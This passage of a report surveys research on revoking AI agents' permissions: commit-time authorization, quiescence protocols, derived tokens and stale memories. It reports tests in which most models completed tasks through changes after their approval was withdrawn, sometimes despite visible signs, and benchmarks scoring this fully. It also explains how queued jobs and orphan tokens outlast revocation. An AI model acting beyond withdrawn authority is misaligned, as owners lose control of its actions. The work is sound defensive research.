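Measuring how quickly people notice bad grants is harder, because the data has to come from companies that have just had a security incident. Their reports would be much more useful if they said who discovered the problem and gave the dates when the grant was made, became harmful, was first used by a thief, was found to be bad, and was revoked. Reports of thefts alone would still give a skewed picture, so companies would also need to publish similar figures for bad grants they found before any misuse. Ethereum's public ledger already dates every approval and revocation, though not when an approval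 became dangerous. A capability registry could supply the same dates for agents in anonymous form.

The renewal formula allows a rough comparison of the two sets of results. Monthly renewals at the testers' error rate help about as much as cutting the average time to notice a harmful grant from 180 days to 103. If companies can find harmful grants faster than that on their own, they could get the same benefit without renewal prompts. If owners refuse harmful renewals as often as Claude Code's users reject plans, r would be 0.61 and a harmful grant would last about 57 days on average, which would be hard to match without prompts.

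## Does revocation stop what a grant has already set going?

Suppose that someone does notice a bad grant and revokes it. People disagree about whether the danger ends there.

Revocation takes effect quickly wherever software checks the grant at every use. Deleting an allow rule stops the next matching command, and PORTICO refused every attempt to reuse an old handle. *RAMPART* (2026), which proposes a design for agents' memory, found that removing a tool from a shared registry makes it unavailable from the agent's next call. The model in its test neither called nor mentioned the removed tool.

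Sceptics reply that these checks only stop new requests. Before the revocation, the agent may have queued a job, used its token to get another, copied a password, or stored the old permission in its memory. Any of these may no longer depend on the grant.

Leftovers like these can cancel most of the benefit of revoking a token quickly. In the earlier example, thieves took ten days on average to use a stolen token, and revoking it within an hour cut the chance of misuse to about 0.4%. If they also held a second key derived from the token, and nobody found that key for a week, the chance would be about 50%.

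### Requests that have already passed the check

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested this on two widely used systems: Kafka, which carries messages between programs, and Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers. Each trial paused a request just after the software authorized it, revoked the permission, waited for the visible sign that the revocation had taken effect, and then released the request. The request went through in all 10 Kafka trials and all 30 Kubernetes trials, with the software behaving as documented.

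Both gaps can be repaired. For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that blocks new uses of the revoked permission and doesn't report the revocation as complete until earlier requests have finished. For Kubernetes, the repair checks the permission again just before saving the change. With these repairs, no forbidden request got through either system, and the authorized work in the trials still finished.

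Santos-Grueiro separates stopping new uses of a grant from closing off the forbidden effects of earlier uses. Neither requires all work to stop, since some work in progress may be harmless. An administrator who hears that a grant has "ended" may therefore need to ask whether new uses have stopped, the forbidden effects of earlier uses have been closed off, or both.

The tests paused requests on purpose, so the result of 10 out of 10 doesn't show how often this happens. A rough calculation suggests that it is rare for ordinary tool calls. If an agent makes 100 calls a day, and each takes two seconds between the check and the effect, a revocation at a random moment has about a 0.2% chance of falling in one of those gaps. But if the agent queues a job every evening to run six hours later, a job is waiting a quarter of the time. Queued work is probably the larger problem for agents, and an attacker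 who expects to lose access could always keep some waiting.

### Commit-time authorization

One way to handle delayed work is to check its authority again just before it takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorization. At the commit point, the service needs at least one complete and current justification for the exact action, even if the agent had a valid approval when it planned the action.

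A justification has up to five parts. The example is an agent about to change the status of ticket 42 in a support system.

| Part | What has to be true of the ticket |
|---|---|
| Grant | Approval 3 covers this change, and nobody has withdrawn it |
| Facts the approval depends on | The ticket is still at version 7, as it was when the owner gave approval 3 |
| Earlier steps | The approval process has finished |
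| Exact match | The request names ticket 42 and this change, not ticket 99 |
| Permitted route | Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that sent the request |

All the parts must belong to the same justification. To see why, suppose the following happens:

1. The owner gives approval 3 for the ticket at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8.
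4. The owner revokes approval 4 but forgets about approval 3.

| Justification | Live grant? | Current version? | Should the change go through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No, the owner revoked it | Yes | No |
| Grant from approval 3, version from approval 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

A program that checked the grant and the version separately would accept the combination in the last row, because both are genuine and current. But the owner has no live approval for changing version 8. Commit-time authorization rejects the combination because the grant and the version each carry the identifier of the justification they came from, and the identifiers don't match. If the owner had left approval 4 in force, it would have been enough by itself, even though approval 3 was out of date.

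The service has to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise a revocation could arrive between the check and the change, as in the Kafka tests. This is harder when one service stores the approvals and another stores the tickets. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service then issues a short-lived reservation that permits that exact change once. The ticket service uses up the reservation as it makes the change.

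A reservation works like a lease, so it can stay in effect after a revocation until it expires. The gap can be short, though. With 300-millisecond reservations, at least 99.69% of changes finished in every run of a test in which 16 programs changed different records at once.

Published security advisories show that products have needed checks of this kind. Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 advisories, all for flaws since fixed, from three agent products. In 12, the product did something that the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. Faster revocation wouldn't have helped in these cases, because nobody had withdrawn anything. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a relevant change, such as an edit to an approved script. One of these was the Cursor flaw described earlier. In another, a queued action ran after someone had tightened the policy. The review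 can't show how common such flaws are, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern a single product.

### How agents behaved after losing approval

An agent might be able to notice for itself that its approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that involved changing records in local services. The prompt told the agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status.

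| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

*Runs in which the agent finished the task through a change it no longer had authority to make. Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter refused some requests.*

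Without a signal, all five models mostly finished the task. Often their tools couldn't show that the owner had withdrawn the approval. But in 14 of the 36 cases, their ordinary tools would have shown the change, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of these and Sonnet in nine.

The notice nearly solved the problem for GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet. The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet checked in only 12. So it seems worth telling agents about revocations instead of relying on them to check.

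Notices can't replace the check at the commit point, because a revocation may come after the agent's last chance to react. In tests with LangChain, a framework for building agents, the model had no turn between the owner's change and the execution of the approved action. LangChain carried out all 28 affected actions without Santos-Grueiro's check and none with it.

The coding tasks were closer to ordinary work. The agents used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to fix old bugs in a Python library and then published the result. They had one approval for production, the version that users get, and a separate one for staging, a test area. Their instructions were to use staging if they lost the production approval.

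GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each did four runs in which the owner silently revoked the production approval and the publishing service checked only that the code was the expected version. All 12 runs published to production. In another 12 runs, the service also checked that the approval was still valid, and none of them published to production. The agents published to staging in 11 of these runs and stopped in the other. The check also let through all 12 production releases whose approval was still valid. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even with a valid approval, so their runs provide little evidence about revocation.

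The difference between 12 and none follows from the design, since only one of the services checked the approval. The agents' choice of the permitted alternative after a refusal is more informative, but they had been told what that alternative was, and many real tasks won't have one.

An agent that acts after its approval is revoked can still get full marks on an ordinary benchmark. Santos-Grueiro added revocable approvals to three tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. When the approval was revoked just before the first change, every model except Qwen still made the change in all three tasks. The benchmark gave full marks each time because it checks only the final database.

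### The cost and the conditions of a final check

The program that selects a justification took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on the first check than a simpler program that enforced the same policy. On average, it added less than a millisecond to the complete path, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The delay would be larger for a service that now checks nothing at the commit point, but still small compared with the seconds a model takes to choose an action.

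Strictness has other drawbacks. If 16 agents prepare changes to the same record, the first change creates a new version and invalidates the other 15 approvals. In the contention tests, at most one request in 16 succeeded. If the policy ties approvals to the ticket's version number, an edit to an unrelated part of the ticket can also cause a refusal. Tying approvals only to the relevant facts avoids this, but somebody has to work out which facts those are.

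The guarantee depends on four conditions. Every action that matters must pass through the checking service. The policy must list every fact on which an approval depends. The services that vouch for those facts must be honest and must not reuse identifiers. The check and the change must be indivisible. Santos-Grueiro's computer-checked proofs show that the design works under these conditions, but not that a particular company's mail provider or code host meets them. A company usually can't change how such a service handles a request.

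### A worker with two sources of authority

An administrator can't tell from a final check at one service whether work is still waiting at others. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, try to establish when a withdrawn authority can no longer cause anything new, a state they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original source of the authority, such as a user or a department.

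Their main example is a worker (a program that carries out jobs for others) that gets its authority from two roots. Suppose a company's sales and support departments share a worker that emails customers. Sales starts a campaign, which places a message in a queue and reserves a sending slot with the mail provider. The company then withdraws the sales department's authority. An administrator cancels the task, revokes its token and sees that the program that started it has stopped.

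| What the administrator sees | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | It has accepted or attempted the request to cancel | Work already under way, and further tasks created by it |
| The provider revokes the token | The provider no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it, and jobs accepted earlier |
| The program stops | That program has exited | Queued messages, timers and jobs on other machines |

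The campaign message entered the queue before any of this happened, so the worker can still send the email. Deleting the worker would prevent that but would also destroy the support department's work. If the administrator leaves the worker running for support, the campaign may go out on authority that the company has withdrawn.

Zhu and Wang's protocol would handle the case in six steps:

1. A central ledger retires the sales authority, after which nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. The same entry records which services are involved and which messages are in transit.
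2. The system finds all work that relies on the sales authority. If support's authority alone is enough for a job, the system can authorize the job again on that basis, for the same action and nothing wider. A job that needs both departments' authority can't continue.
3. Each service puts up a fence, a permanent rule that refuses any action under the retired authority. It also writes a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted before the fence was up.
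4. The system matches every message between services with a single outcome: accepted, refused or expired. Without this step, two services could both report that they had nothing left to do while a message was travelling from one to the other.
5. Each service signs a report on its fence, its receipts and any remaining work.
6. A separate program combines the reports and gives a verdict.

In the example, the worker may still pick up the campaign message, but the mail provider's fence rejects it. Support's emails go out as usual.

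The verdict is "quiescent" if the reports are complete and consistent and nothing can still act under the old authority. It is "not quiescent" if the program has identified something that still can, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never changes either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent", so a service that fails to answer can't count as stopped.

Zhu and Wang wrote down the expected results of 17 tests, and their prototype matched all of them. The most useful tests compared ways of stopping an already scheduled action. The action still ran in both tests that used only cancellation, and in the one where the ledger retired the authority but the service had no fence. It failed in both tests that used the ledger and the fence together. So the fence stopped the scheduled action, while the ledger prevented new permissions.

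The tests ran locally with no live provider, and the "effects" were harmless records. The 17 out of 17 result therefore shows that the prototype follows its own rules, but not that a real queue or mail provider could supply the fences and reports. The protocols that agents use today treat cancellation as a request, which a service may not be able to honour in time.

If a service will neither list its pending work nor install a fence, an observer can't always tell whether it has nothing left to do or still has a delayed action, because the two cases look identical from outside. Better engineering of the central program can't remove this limit. A company that used the protocol now would probably see "indeterminate" often, but the verdict would tell the administrator which service to contact.

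### Derived credentials and the history they depend on

When an agent uses one credential to obtain another, there may be no record connecting the two. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, point out that the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another doesn't require such a link, so revoking the first token may leave the second working. HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores secrets and issues tokens, revokes a token's "children" (the tokens created from it) along with it, but it can also issue "orphan" tokens, which keep working after the token used to create them is revoked.

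*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a remedy in which every token records its parent. A service that receives a token follows the chain back to the original grant and refuses the token if anyone has revoked a link. Longer chains take longer to check. If each lookup takes 20 milliseconds, a token five steps from the original grant adds about a tenth of a second to every request. As an alternative, the paper suggests making all tokens expire after about five minutes, so that a revoked token soon fails to renew.

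Following a single chain isn't enough when an agent has authority from more than one source. *VERA* (2026) handles this case by withdrawing one link in the delegation graph and letting every agent with another valid path keep its authority. This requires a record of the paths, and Choi and colleagues asked how much history the system must store.

In one example, an organization gives agent 1 permission to export data, and agent 1 passes it to agent 2, which schedules an export. The organization then revokes agent 1's permission. Agent 2's export must now fail, but if the organization had also given agent 2 the permission directly, the export must go ahead. A list of who may export data would be the same in both cases before the revocation, so the system can't use it to decide whether to block the export.

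The number of histories that produce the same list grows very fast with the number of agents. Suppose the organization gives a permission to agent 1, which passes it to agent 2, and so on down a line of N agents. The organization or any agent could also have given the permission directly to an agent further down the line, which makes N(N-1)/2 possible shortcuts. Adding a shortcut leaves the list unchanged, because everyone already has the permission, but it could change who keeps the permission after a later revocation. With ten agents there are 45 possible shortcuts, each either present or absent, so 2^45, or about 35 trillion, different histories produce the same list.

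These histories can be told apart with 45 yes-or-no facts, which a database can store in a few bytes. But an agent may work from a summary that omits them. Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of cases that had the same current permissions but needed opposite answers after the same revocation. With the full history, GPT-5.6 got both answers right in 30 of 32 pairs. With a short automatic summary, it got both right in none of them, which was unavoidable because the two summaries in each pair were identical.

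Letting the model keep its own notes worked better, but not well enough to rely on. Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right from its notes and 94 from an exact record of the grants. Gemma 4 got 61 right from its notes and 88 from the exact record. The exact record would have fitted in the space allowed for notes, so the models had room for better notes.

The practical conclusion is to keep the record of grants outside the model and have ordinary software enforce it. In a further test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions when the permission check was only advisory, and all eight took effect. In a separate run with a binding check, its judgment was no better and it attempted eight more, but the check blocked them all. All the cases were synthetic, and the binding check had an accurate record of the grants, which a real company would have to maintain.

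### Old policies in an agent's memory

An agent may also remember a rule after the organization has withdrawn it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored pairs of contradictory policies in five memory systems for agents. In one pair, an old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and a newer one forbade it. Many of these systems mark an outdated entry as invalid but keep it as a record.

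Two of the systems returned the revoked policy and always ranked it above its replacement, though one did so only because the researchers had switched off a filter that is on by default. Agents using these two systems took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out the invalid entries before the agents saw them reduced it to zero.

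The agents remembered policies, not access tokens, so they gained no new power. If the service checks authority at the commit point, it will refuse requests based on outdated memories. The danger is greater when an agent is technically able to act and relies on its memory to know whether it should, as with an agent that can read out card numbers and must decide when to do so.

Deleting an entry may not remove what the agent learned from it, either. *GateMem* (2026), a test of agents whose memory is shared by several people, includes cases in which an agent used its remaining history to reconstruct or confirm deleted information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing what happens to an assistant's project notes when a collaborator loses access and later regains it. A registry's list of derived grants wouldn't cover such notes unless someone recorded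 them.

### Copied secrets and past effects

A "quiescent" verdict covers only future actions. Zhu and Wang say it doesn't mean that earlier actions have been reversed or that information an agent has already seen has been erased.

Once a secret has been copied, revocation cannot undo the copying, but changing the secret can prevent further use of the copy. After its breach, Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, would not be enough to remove the risk. If a project's settings contained the password to a customer's database, deleting the project would remove Vercel's copy, but the attacker would still have one and the database would still accept it. The customer would have to change the password at the database.

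Vercel told customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting anything. That order is also practical, because the project's settings may be the customer's only list of which secrets to replace.

Replacing the password stops the attacker from logging in again, but the attacker still has any records already copied from the database. The customer may have to warn the people concerned, and must check whether the records contain further secrets, as Cloudflare did after the Drift theft.

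Some effects can be corrected, such as a wrong status on a ticket or a wrong price in an email. The correction is a new action and needs its own authority. An agent that has lost its grant can't make the correction, so a person has to make it or approve a new, narrower grant for it.
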